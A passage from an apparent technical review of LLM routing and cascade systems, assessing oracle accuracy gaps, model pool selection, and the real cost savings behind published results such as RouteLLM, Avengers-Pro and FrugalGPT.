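| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 87.4% | $36.17 | 82.8% | $1.80 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.9% | $57.25 | 53.8% | $0.20 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 69.7% | $27.85 | 73.1% | $0.74 |
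| τ²-Bench (tasks that need tools) | 70.1% | $61.67 | 40.3% | $11.67 |

Qwen3-235B scored at least as well as GPT-5 on three of the ten tests and came within five points on two more. On SimpleQA, it scored six points higher at less than 0.5% of the cost. But GPT-5 was far ahead on science, expert questions and tool use, so the savings from replacing it everywhere would not have justified the lost accuracy. Other inexpensive models came close to GPT-5 on mathematics. Qwen3-Thinking, a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering, solved 52 of the 60 AIME problems for $1.13, while GPT-5 solved 53. On software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 34.6%, more than twice GPT-5's score. Models with similar accuracy and cost also differed in response time, which the section on serving experiments covers.

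All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and providers have since replaced most of them, but the top models of late 2026 still have different strengths (see the background section). A test from October 2026 shows differences within a single subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and that 98.4% were answered correctly by at least one model. So for about five in six of the questions the best model missed, at least one other model was right.

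### How much an oracle would gain

In the small pool, Li and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, the best single model, averages 68.0% and the oracle averages 91.6%. The 23.6-point difference means that at least one other model was right on roughly three quarters of the questions Qwen3-8B got wrong. These averages weight each test equally, although AIME has 60 questions and some others have more than a thousand.

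Li and colleagues also calculated that a chooser that knew only which test a question came from, and always used the best model for that test, would score 73.1%. So about five of the 23.6 points come from broad differences between tests. The other 18.5 require choosing between models *within* a test, so a router that only recognises a question's subject can't get them.

| Pool | Best single model | Best model for each test | Oracle |
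|---|---|---|---|
| 20 small models | 68.0% | 73.1% | 91.6% |
| 13 flagship models | 66.0% | 69.2% | 85.7% |

On the questions that Li and colleagues held back for testing, the flagship oracle would have cost $23, compared with $126 for GPT-5, and scored almost 20 points higher. *The Routing Plateau* found that an oracle beat the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points across five benchmarks. Real routers have captured only a small part of these gains, as the section on retests shows.

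### Could a router have found the right model?

An oracle gap of 20 points can overstate how much a better router would gain, because the oracle score counts a question as correct whenever any model answers it correctly, even by luck.

Suppose eight models guess at random and independently on questions with four options. Each is wrong three quarters of the time, so all eight are wrong on (3/4)⁸, or about 10%, of questions. The oracle's accuracy is therefore about 90%. Each model scores 25% on average, and no router could average more than that, because nothing in a question indicates which model will guess correctly.

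Shihab and colleagues measured an oracle accuracy of 91.3% for eight real models on 300 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The best single model scored 60.7%, so it was clearly not just guessing. Even so, luck could account for the entire gap. A model that knew 47.6% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 60.7%. If the other seven knew nothing that this model didn't, and all eight guessed independently when they did not know, the oracle would score

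0.476 + 0.524 × 0.90 = 94.8%,

which is more than the real pool achieved. The measured gap is thus no evidence that any of the other models knew something the best one didn't.

The same problem affects some of the figures in the previous section. GPQA is also a four-option test, and on the held-back questions the small pool's oracle scores 97.0%, compared with 59.3% for the best model. Twenty models guessing at random would give an oracle accuracy of 99.7%.

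Tests that a model can't pass by guessing are more informative. On AIME, where the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, the small pool's oracle gap is only 9 points. But on MBPP, where a program has to pass its tests, the oracle scores 93.7% and the best model scores 75.5%. On SWE-Bench, the flagship oracle scores 66.0% and the best model scores 35.3%. Blind guessing can't explain gaps like these, so the models succeed on different problems. Some of the successes may still be flukes that the same model would not repeat.

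*The Routing Plateau* checks for such flukes using ten new answers from each of nine models to each of 5,000 questions. It counts a model as right on a question only if most of its ten answers were right. Under this rule, the oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap between the oracle and the best router remained. If the gap had consisted mainly of one-off successes, most of it would have disappeared. In the extreme case from the theory section, where ten models each have a 10% chance on every question, the oracle's accuracy would fall from 65% to almost zero.

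The check removes luck that varies between runs, but not luck that repeats. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may pick the same option every time, and on some questions that option will be correct. In the MMLU experiment, Shihab and colleagues took each model's most probable option as its answer, so ten repetitions would have produced identical answers. A model can also reach the right answer through the same faulty reasoning each time, or have memorized it because the question appeared in its training data. A language model used as a grader may repeatedly accept the same bad answer. Rewording the questions and shuffling the options would expose some of this luck.

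A majority vote also hides some of the variation in a model's answers. A model that is right six times out of ten on a question counts as right, but a router that sends it the question will get a wrong answer four times out of ten. The ten-sample result makes it unlikely that oracle gaps are mostly random noise, but it doesn't show how much of those gaps a router could predict in advance.

### Choosing which models to keep

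Adding models to a pool can't lower the oracle's accuracy, but each new model usually helps less than the one before. Li and colleagues found that the largest gains came from expanding a very small pool to a moderate one, and that further models added little. They also found that a pool of the models with the highest average accuracy beat a random pool of the same size. Since every extra model has to be tested, maintained and covered by the router, a small, well-chosen pool is usually better than a large one.

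Two good models may succeed on the same questions, so average accuracy is not the ideal criterion for choosing a pool. An alternative is to start with the model that the organisation would otherwise use for everything, and look for models that succeed where it fails. Suppose it gets ten questions wrong. Of these, model A answers questions 1 to 6 correctly, B answers 1 to 5, and C answers 7 to 9. A and B each answer more of the ten than C does, but together they cover only six, while A and C cover nine.

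*Greedy selection* finds such combinations by repeatedly adding the model that correctly answers the most questions not yet covered. Here it takes A first, then C. It doesn't always find the best pool, but Shihab and colleagues apply a classic theorem to show that it always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage for a pool of that size. At each step, adding some model from the best pool of s models would close at least 1/s of the gap in coverage between that pool and the greedy one. The greedy choice adds at least as much coverage, so after s steps at most (1 − 1/s)ˢ of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

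The guarantee matters mainly for very large collections, because a computer can try every possible set in a small one. There are only 15,504 ways to choose five models from 20, for example. Finding the set with the best coverage is a version of the "maximum coverage" problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Xu and colleagues use maximum coverage to prove that their own routing problem is also NP-hard. In experiments by Shihab and colleagues, greedy selection achieved between 85% and 100% of the best possible coverage, averaging 99.7%.

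The practical benefit was much less impressive. On new questions, the coverage of the greedy pools usually fell within the normal range for randomly chosen pools, and better coverage didn't lead to better routing. One likely reason is that coverage counts lucky guesses. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random will correctly answer about a quarter of the questions the first model gets wrong, and greedy selection may choose it over a competent model that fails on the same questions as the first. An organisation should therefore measure coverage on tasks whose answers are hard to guess, and test the chosen pool and its router on questions not used in the selection.

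Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FlexRouter*, go a step further and choose a new set of complementary models for every query. Their system calls several models, in the hope that at least one answer will be right. It learns a quality score q for each model on each query, and a similarity s for each pair of models. It picks the model with the highest score first. The value of adding a second model is then

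q² × (1 − s²).

A model with quality 0.9 and similarity 0.95 to the first has a value of 0.08, while a weaker but more distinctive model, with quality 0.7 and similarity 0.2, has a value of 0.47, so the system adds the weaker model. It keeps adding models until the next one's value falls below a chosen fraction of the first model's.

Wei and colleagues tested this on two collections of records, covering 3,811 and 5,000 models, and chose up to ten models per query. In the smaller collection, at least one chosen model was right on 86.3% of queries on average, against 83.3% for EmbedLLM, an earlier method that picks the ten highest-scoring models regardless of similarity. In the larger one, the figures were 99.1% and 98.0%. Stopping earlier reduced the average number of calls from 10 to 6.4 on the larger collection's main tests, while the share of queries that at least one chosen model got right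 fell only from 98.9% to 97.7%.

These percentages measure coverage, but a user needs one answer, so something still has to pick the right one from the ten. Guessing can also raise coverage. WinoGrande offers two options per question, so ten coin flips would include the right answer 99.9% of the time, slightly more often than the ten models the system chose. The largest improvements over EmbedLLM were on multiple-choice tests, including eight points on the reasoning test MuSR and nearly eight on GPQA. On mathematics and instruction-following tests, where guessing rarely works, the differences ranged from a gain of one point to a loss of two. Models chosen because they disagree with each other can easily cover a short list of options, and that coverage may have little to do with what they know.

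### Are models' errors becoming more alike?

Complementarity could shrink as models improve, especially if developers train them on similar data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models using two large public collections of test results, and found that when both models got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Related models agreed most, but one Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors. This suggests that errors will converge as models get better, though the evidence comes from comparing models with each other and not from following the field over several years.

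Two studies from 2026 also found strong similarities. In the Colombian law test, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. The study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research with other questions, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

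Routing depends more on whether models fail on the same questions than on whether they give the same wrong answer. In the Colombian results, a majority vote of the 15 models scored only 84.3%, six points below the best single model, because models that were wrong tended to choose the same option. Yet at least one model was right on nearly every question. Shared wrong answers can therefore make a vote much less accurate and still leave a large oracle gap.

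None of these studies tracks the oracle gap over time on a fixed set of questions, so they can't show that it is shrinking. If it shrinks, routers will have fewer chances to be more accurate than the best single model, but they could still save money on questions that a cheap model also gets right.

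## Experiments with routers that choose before any model answers

To save that money, a router has to recognise from the query alone which questions a cheap model will answer well enough. It learns this from past queries, and almost every published router goes through the same steps:

1. Developers collect queries like those that the system will receive.
2. Every model in the pool answers them, and a program, a person or another model grades the answers.
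3. The developers train a predictor that estimates from a query's text how well each model will do, or which of two models will do better.
4. They try out thresholds on a separate set of queries and keep the one that saves the most at an acceptable quality.
5. For each new query, the router compares its prediction with the threshold and calls one model.

Step 4 needs queries that weren't used in training because a predictor looks more reliable on its training data than it is on new queries. A fair test of the finished router needs a third set of queries, since the developers picked the threshold that happened to work best on the second set.

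### Hybrid LLM: learning from automatic scores

Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first experiments of this kind in *Hybrid LLM*. They took 10,000 training queries from MixInstruct, a public collection of tasks such as question answering and summarising, and sampled ten answers to each query from every model. They graded the answers with BART score, an automatic measure of text quality that uses a small language model. Their router, a text classifier with 300 million weights, reads each query once and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Queries that score above a threshold go to the cheap model.

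The researchers trained this classifier with three kinds of label:

- The *yes-or-no label* records whether one answer from the cheap model scored at least as well as one from the strong model.
- The *probability label* uses all ten answers. If the cheap model holds its own in three comparisons out of ten, the label is 0.3.
- The *probability label with a margin* also counts a cheap answer as good enough if it scores only slightly lower than the strong one.

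The margin matters when the models are far apart in quality. When FLAN-T5 (800 million weights) was paired with Llama-2 (13 billion weights), the plain probability label was zero for almost 90% of queries, so the classifier had little to learn from. The researchers chose the margin that spread the labels as widely as possible.

The table gives results for the router trained with a margin. The middle columns show how much the BART score fell when the router sent 20% or 40% of queries to the cheap model instead of sending every query to the strong model. For the last column, the researchers set a threshold on 500 queries to keep the loss below 1%, then applied it to the test set.

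| Cheap model | Strong model | Loss at 20% | Loss at 40% | Share sent to cheap model at the chosen threshold (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.5% (1.4%) |
| Llama-2 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 2.9% | 15.7% (0.5%) |
| FLAN-T5 0.8B | Llama-2 13B | 4.7% | 10.3% | 5.1% (1.0%) |

The paper's headline result, up to 40% fewer calls to the strong model with no drop in quality, comes from the first row. The two models in that row are so similar that an organisation could nearly have used the smaller one for every query. In the third row, where doing so would seriously reduce quality, the router could safely move only one query in twenty to the smaller model.

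The headline figure is based on the number of calls, so the money saved depends on prices. The losses are percentages of BART score, so a 2.9% loss does not mean that 2.9% more answers are wrong. Ding and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the same answers. The gap between two models in GPT-4's grades correlated only loosely with the gap in BART score, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.46 depending on the pair. When the correlation was weaker, the router was less useful as measured by GPT-4's grades.

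The router added only 0.04 seconds per query, while the smaller Llama-2 took 8 seconds and the larger took almost 15.

### RouteLLM: learning from people's votes

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) relied mainly on human judgement. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. After cleaning the data, the researchers had about 65,000 votes on 64 models, but on average fewer than 0.1% of the votes compared any given pair. They therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by rating, and treated any comparison between a model in the top two tiers and one in the third as a comparison between a "strong" model and a "weak" one.

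They also added labels from two other sources. For about 1,500 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, they compared both models' answers with the correct ones. For about 120,000 chat queries, they used GPT-4 to compare its own answers with those of Mixtral 8x7B, a cheaper open model. The second set cost about $700.

From these data they trained four predictors of the probability that the strong model wins:

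- *Similarity-weighted ranking* computes a strength rating for each class of model afresh for every query. It uses all the past votes but gives those on the most similar queries about ten times the weight of those on unrelated ones.
- *Matrix factorisation*, a technique from film recommendation, represents each model and each query as a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score. The strong model's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is its score minus the weak model's. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance.
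- *BERT* is a small text classifier.
- *Llama 3 8B* is a language model that the researchers trained to output the likely winner.

The router calls the strong model when the predicted probability reaches a threshold. To compare routers, Ong and colleagues defined

performance gap recovered = (router's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score).

The share of the gap recovered is 0 for the weak model alone and 1 for the strong model alone. Random routing recovers half the gap by sending half the queries to the strong model, which is the midpoint of the straight line from the theory section. A good router recovers the same share while sending fewer queries to the strong model.

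The next table shows the share of queries that each router had to send to GPT-4 to close half the performance gap between Mixtral and GPT-4. The first figure in each cell is for routers trained on Arena votes alone, and the second is for routers trained on those votes plus extra labels. MT Bench has 160 open-ended questions, with answers graded by a language model, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems.

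| Router | MT Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 38% → 23% | 56% → 35% | 54% → 41% |
| Matrix factorisation | 25% → 13% | 45% → 35% | 54% → 39% |
| BERT | 78% → 20% | 49% → 41% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% → 32% | 49% → 35% | 56% → 34% |

Routers trained on Arena votes alone were about as good as chance on MMLU and slightly worse on GSM8K. Arena visitors rarely ask exam questions, so the routers had seen little that resembled these tests. Adding the MMLU labels, which made up less than 2% of the training data, cut the required share to between 35% and 41%. A small set of graded queries from an organisation's own traffic may therefore help it more than a large public collection.

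The best results, on MT Bench, call for some caution. The test is so short that random routing's result varied by four points either way. Language models also graded the test and supplied most of the extra training labels, so a router may have learned some of the graders' preferences. A different router performed best on each test, and the published savings use the best one each time, although a company has to choose its router beforehand.

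Researchers who have only right-or-wrong records must first turn them into votes for one model or the other, and their method affects what the router learns. *CARROT* (2025) describes two methods. One declares the strong model the winner only when it is right and the cheap model is wrong. The other, from the routing company Not Diamond, also favors the strong model when both are wrong. This second method teaches a router to send questions that neither model can answer to the expensive model, whereas the λ rule would send them to the cheap one.

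### 95% of the score and 95% of the gap

When Ong and colleagues announced RouteLLM, they reported that it cut costs by more than 85% on MT Bench, 45% on MMLU and 35% on GSM8K compared with sending every query to GPT-4, "while still achieving 95% of GPT-4's performance", meaning 95% of its score. On MT Bench, Mixtral alone already had about 89% of GPT-4's score, so to reach 95% the router had to close only about half of the gap between the two models.

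The table compares the two standards. Mixtral's scores are approximate, worked out from GPT-4's score and the published halfway point.

| Test | Mixtral | GPT-4 | 95% of GPT-4's score | Share of gap recovered at that score | Score needed to recover 95% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (out of 10) | 8.3 | 9.3 | 8.8 | about 50% | 9.25 |
| MMLU | 69% | 81% | 77% | 66% | 80.4% |
| GSM8K | 64% | 86% | 82% | 80% | 84.9% |

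The two standards are closer together when the cheap model is weaker. They differ widely on MT Bench, where recovering 95% of the gap would mean reaching more than 99% of GPT-4's score.

Random routing can also reach 95% of the score while saving a good deal of money. The savings below are based on Ong and colleagues' prices of $24.70 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $0.24 for Mixtral.

| Test | Share sent to GPT-4: router | Random | Saving: router | Random |
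|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 13% | 49% | 86% | 50% |
| MMLU | 54% | 63% | 46% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 63% | 80% | 36% | 20% |

The routers' ability to tell queries apart accounts for 36, 9 and 16 percentage points of the savings, and the rest comes from accepting a lower score.

The paper also highlights a smaller cost saving of 3.66 times on MT Bench. This figure compares the router with random routing in the same setting, where random routing needs 3.66 times as many GPT-4 calls to recover half the gap. The router is about seven times cheaper than GPT-4 alone.

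A stricter target shrinks the savings. To recover 80% of the gap, the best routers sent 31% of queries to GPT-4 on MT Bench and 70% on MMLU, saving 68% and 29% respectively. Running the router cost between $3 and $39 per million queries, at most 0.4% of the cost of answering them with GPT-4.

### Nearest neighbours and clusters

A router can look up how the models did on similar past queries instead of using a trained classifier. It finds those queries by comparing *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

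A *nearest-neighbour router* finds the k past queries closest to the new one and calculates, for each model,

estimated error = wrong answers on those k queries / k.

The router then applies the λ rule to these estimates. Suppose k is 10, and the cheap model got two of the ten queries wrong while the strong model got one wrong. The estimated gain from the strong model is 10 points. If a right answer is worth a dollar, that gain is worth 10 cents. The strong model costs only 3.6 cents more, so the router calls it. If the cheap model had made one fewer mistake, the estimated gain would be zero and the query would go to the cheap model. A larger k makes the estimate steadier but includes queries less similar to the new one.

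A *clustering router* sorts the past queries into groups beforehand and records each model's results for each group. The usual method, k-means, starts by placing a chosen number of centres among the embeddings. It then assigns every query to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its queries, and repeats these two steps until little changes.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond GPT-5*, built a router called Avengers-Pro in this way, with eight models and 2,603 questions from six benchmarks. It works as follows:

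1. An embedding model turns each question into a list of 4,096 numbers. A random 70% of the questions serve for calibration and the rest for testing.
2. K-means sorts the calibration questions into 60 clusters of about 30 each.
3. Within each cluster, the system rescales the models' accuracies so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. It rescales their costs in the same way, from 0 for the cheapest to 1 for the most expensive. Each model's score is then α × accuracy + (1 − α) × (1 − cost), where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy counts.
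4. For a new query, the system finds the four nearest clusters, adds up each model's scores in them, and calls the model with the highest total.

In a cluster with three invented models, the scores might look like this:

| Model | Accuracy (rescaled) | Cost (rescaled) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 50% (0) | $0.10 (0) | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 70% (0.5) | $0.50 (0.2) | 0.74 | **0.65** | 0.56 |
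| Strong | 90% (1) | $2.10 (1) | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.80** |

As α rises, the choice moves from the cheap model to the middle one and then to the strong one. Zhang and colleagues compared several settings with GPT-5, the best single model in their pool:

| System | Average accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.3% | $47.96 |
| Avengers-Pro, α = 0.39 | 56.2% | $17.81 |
| Avengers-Pro, α = 0.53 | 62.7% | $35.05 |
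| Avengers-Pro, α = 1 | 66.7% | $47.13 |

The headline saving of 27% is therefore at the same accuracy as GPT-5. The 63% saving is at 90% of GPT-5's score, where choosing at random between GPT-5 and Qwen3-Thinking would already save about 30%. The advertised 7% gain in accuracy is relative to GPT-5's score and amounts to 4.4 percentage points.

More than half of that gain comes from ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with only about 60 questions in the test portion. The comparison may also be uneven. GPT-5's 84.85% on the science test GPQA is exactly 168 of all 198 questions, which suggests that the single models' scores cover every question while the router's scores cover only the held-out ones. Avengers-Pro still scored higher than GPT-5 when Li and colleagues ran both on the same test questions, though by a smaller margin (see the section on retests).

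The rescaling in step 3 has a weakness in principle, because it discards the size of the differences. In a pool of two models, if the strong one is more accurate in a cluster, it scores α there and the cheap one scores 1 − α, whether the lead is one point or fifty. The λ rule would select the strong model for a fifty-point lead, but perhaps not for a one-point lead.

*The Avengers* (2025), an earlier version of the method without the cost term, gave stable results with anywhere from about 14 to 140 clusters. With fewer, the groups were too coarse. With more, nearly every calibration question had its own cluster, so the router memorised which model happened to be right on each one. Accuracy on those questions climbed towards the oracle's, while accuracy on new questions fell sharply.

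### Buying several cheap answers

The routers described so far compare one cheap answer with one expensive answer. When the cheap model is much weaker, a single answer from it is rarely good enough, so the router sends nearly everything to the strong model. *BEST-Route* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) adds options in between by letting the router ask a cheap model for several answers and keep the best one.

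Suppose an answer from a cheap model costs 1 unit and an answer from a strong model costs 20, and each cheap answer to a query has an independent 60% chance of being as good as the strong model's. Three cheap answers cost 3 units, and the chance that at least one is as good as the strong model's is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the cheap model makes the same mistake every time, the extra answers don't help.

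The router therefore has to predict what kind of query it has received. For every combination of cheap model and number of answers, it estimates the chance that the best answer will match that of a strong reference model such as GPT-4o. It then picks the cheapest combination that is likely enough to match, or calls the reference model if there is none. Unlike a cascade, it fixes the number of answers before any are generated.

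The system also has to pick the best answer, and a large judge would use up the savings, so the researchers trained a small scoring model. They generated 20 answers to each training query and scored them with armoRM, a grading model with 8 billion weights. They then trained the small model to rank the best, middle and worst answers in the same order as armoRM's scores.

They report cost reductions of up to 60% with a quality loss of less than 1%. They measured this loss as a difference in armoRM scores, which they also used to train the system to choose answers. The researchers offer separate evidence that armoRM is a reasonable measure of quality, but a system trained to favor high scores on one measure will tend to do better on that measure than on others.

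*RoBoN* (Geuter and Kornhardt, 2025) samples several answers to each question from across a pool of models. This raised accuracy by up to 3.4 percentage points over sampling the same number of answers from any single model.

### When a new model joins the pool

How much work a new model causes depends on what the router has learned. Hybrid LLM's labels compare two particular models, so in principle a new pair requires answers to thousands of queries and retraining. But the old router still worked when the quality gap between the new models rose and fell on the same queries as the gap between the old ones. When the two gaps had a correlation of 0.76, the router could send 40% of queries to the cheaper new model for a loss of at most 4.1%, but it was of little use when the correlation was near zero.

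RouteLLM's routers, which were trained on tiers of models, transferred better to new models. Ong and colleagues used them without retraining to choose between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and between two sizes of Llama 3.1. To recover 80% of the gap on MT Bench, the best router sent 36% of calls to the strong model for the Claude pair and 29% for the Llama pair, while random routing sent 72% and 76%. Such a router learns which queries tend to be hard, but it can't account for a new model's unusual strength in a subject such as contract law.

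Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, let the router take in that kind of information without retraining. They first sort many queries into clusters, which requires no answers or grades. They then assign a much smaller set of queries with known answers to the same clusters. A new model has to answer only the small set, and its error rate in each cluster becomes its profile. The router finds each incoming query's cluster and applies the λ rule to the models' error rates there.

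The clusters are built using the large ungraded set because clusters built from the small set alone would overfit it. Jitkrittum and colleagues, who later named the method UniRoute, prove a bound on how much worse it can be than the best possible router. The bound depends on how far a model's error rate in a cluster differs from its chance of failing on a particular query, so a cluster that mixes easy and hard questions is a poor predictor of how a model will do on any one of them.

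The study's largest test used 112 models. The router was trained on two thirds of them and then chose among the rest, which it had not seen. It did almost as well as a router trained on all 112. A nearest-neighbour router did worse because it could use only the small graded set, a tenth of the questions. The test measured cost by the number of weights in each model, which is a stand-in for computing work but a poor guide to providers' prices.

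### How far the savings carry over

When a router beats random mixing on new questions, its developers have shown that a query's text contains information useful for routing. Another organisation still can't tell from this result how much it would save.

The published figures are hard to compare, even with one another. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that each research team reports savings at its own chosen quality level, with its own models and tests. *Adaptive Computation in the LLM Era* audits 15 systems and finds that teams also count costs differently. Some leave out the router's own calls, rejected answers or time spent queueing, and teams use prices from different dates.

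The choice of model pair matters most in Hybrid LLM's results, where sending 40% of queries to the cheaper model did not lower the quality score with one pair but lowered it by a tenth with another. Routing is safe when the two models are close in quality, but a well-informed buyer might then do without the strong model altogether. If the cheap model fails on almost everything, the router can send it almost no queries without losing quality.

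How much each query sent to the cheaper model saves depends on the price gap. GPT-4 cost about 100 times as much as Mixtral in Ong and colleagues' calculation, so sending 54% of queries to GPT-4 saved 46%. Claude Fable 5.2 costs only four times as much as Sonnet 5.5, so the same split would save 0.46 × (1 − 1/4), or about 35%. Ong and colleagues also assumed single questions averaging 95 input and 264 output tokens, which is very different from an agent's work (see the section on billing studies).

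The mix of queries affects both the share sent to GPT-4 and the quality of the answers. At the setting that recovers 80% of the quality gap, an organisation with only MT Bench-style chat would send 31% of queries to GPT-4 and save 68% of the cost. If half its queries were exam questions like those in MMLU, the share would rise to about 51% and the saving would fall to 49%, even with the best router for each kind of query.

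That calculation assumes that the router has been trained on both kinds of query. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead built routers from Chatbot Arena queries and tested them on benchmark questions. The nearest-neighbour router did worse than random mixing over the range of budgets. The most robust router described each query by seven yes-or-no features, such as whether it needs several steps of reasoning. It was the only one to match the best single model's accuracy, which it did at 97% of that model's cost.

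A router can also stop matching models to queries without any sign of it in its average score. *LLMRank* (2025) reports that many routers end up sending most queries to whichever model is best at a given cost, regardless of the query. An organisation can detect this on a sample of its own queries by counting how often the router picks each model and comparing its results with those of a random mix of models that costs the same.

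## Experiments with cascades that check a cheap answer first

Unlike a router, a cascade runs the cheap model before deciding whether to call the strong model, and uses the cheap model's answer to make that decision. This means paying for the cheap answer even when it is discarded. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on how the cascade checks answers.

### FrugalGPT and the 98% saving

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built one of the first cascades of language models. They had twelve commercial models from five providers to choose from. At March 2023 prices, GPT-4 cost 150 times as much per input token as GPT-J, a small open model.

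Their cascade calls up to three models in turn. After each of the first two answers, a scorer reads the query and the answer and outputs a reliability score between 0 and 1. The researchers made the scorer by training DistilBERT, a text model much smaller than any in the pool, on queries with known answers. If the score is above the threshold for the model that gave the answer, the cascade returns that answer. Otherwise it calls the next model. If it reaches the third model, it returns that model's answer without scoring it.

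A search program looks for the three models, their order and the two thresholds that give the highest accuracy on the training queries while keeping the cascade's average cost within a budget. Twelve models can form 1,320 ordered lists of three, each with many possible thresholds. To shorten the search, the program skips lists whose models rarely disagree, because a second model can't correct the first one's answer by repeating it. It also calculates the results for only a few thresholds and uses them to estimate the rest.

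One of the three datasets, HEADLINES, has 10,000 financial headlines. The task is to decide whether each one implies that the gold price is rising, falling or staying level, or implies nothing about it. With a budget of $6.50, a fifth of what GPT-4 cost, the program chose a cascade of GPT-J, then AI21's J1-L, then GPT-4. The cascade kept GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96 and J1-L's if it scored above 0.37. It cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. The accuracy gain was possible because GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-J was right on about 6% of the headlines.

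Chen and colleagues then calculated how cheaply a cascade could match the best single model on each dataset:

| Dataset | Task | Best single model | Its cost | Cascade's cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEADLINES | direction of the gold price | GPT-4 | $33.10 | $0.60 | 98.3% |
| OVERRULING | whether a sentence overrules an earlier legal case | GPT-4 | $9.70 | $2.60 | 73.3% |
| COQA | questions about a passage | GPT-3 | $72.50 | $29.60 | 59.2% |

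The paper's reported saving of "up to 98%" comes from the HEADLINES experiment. The $0.60 spent there would have paid for GPT-4 to answer only about 2% of the headlines, even if the other models had been free. Small models with a trained scorer could therefore almost replace GPT-4 at sorting headlines into four classes, but this is weak evidence that they could do so on harder tasks. An organisation with thousands of labelled headlines could also have trained a small model to do the whole task, an option that Chen and colleagues describe but don't test.

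A trained scorer needs labelled queries that resemble those it will score in use. It can also be too cautious. On one COQA question, all three models gave the same answer, but the scorer rated the first two too low to accept, so the query incurred the cost of all three. The section on retests covers others' tests of FrugalGPT.

### The cheap model's own confidence

A model calculates a probability for every candidate token as it writes. If the provider reveals these probabilities, a cascade can use them as a confidence score at no extra cost. Bouchard compared such scores with trained scorers on a pool of eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points a two-model cascade gained over the best single model for the same budget, averaged over many budgets.

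| Benchmark | Token probabilities | Scorer trained on correctness | Scorer trained on benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 5.7 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

The first score is free and measures how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few candidates for each token. The second comes from a scorer similar to FrugalGPT's but simpler, which uses the question and answer to predict whether the answer is right. It did worse than the first score on every benchmark. The third scorer uses the same inputs as the second but predicts how much better the next model would do, which is the quantity the λ rule requires. It did best on three benchmarks.

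FrugalGPT's cascades had three models, but two are usually enough. Bouchard found that allowing three, four or five models failed to improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. One reason is that real confidence scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 63% to 80% of the time. With simulated scores that did so 90% of the time, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gain disappeared when the simulated scores partly reflected how hard a question was for the other models too.

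Confident mistakes are the typical failure of this kind of check. Dou, Lian and Li (2026) point out in *Conformal Cascade* that no threshold can separate questions a model gets confidently wrong from questions that are easy for it. Both get high scores, so a threshold strict enough to escalate the first kind would escalate the second as well.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

Some tasks supply a text that contains the answer, such as a research paper or an earlier conversation. *AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) uses that text to check a cheap model's answer. After the model answers the question, the system gives it the text, the question and its own answer, and asks it to judge whether the answer is correct. The system repeats this check several times with some randomness, and the fraction of "correct" verdicts becomes the confidence score. In one example, Llama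 2 answered that the legendary emperor Shen Nong drank tea in 1990, but rejected that answer after checking it against the passage, which gives the date as about 2737 B.C.

Models are often poor judges of their own answers, so AutoMix treats the score from a model's self-check as unreliable evidence. Its decision program learns from as few as 50 labelled examples which scores tend to go with questions that the cheap model can answer, that only the strong model can answer, or that neither can. It then weighs expected quality against λ times cost. On one set of questions about research papers, very low scores mostly meant that GPT-4 would fail too, so the program kept the cheap model's answer and avoided the cost of calling GPT-4.

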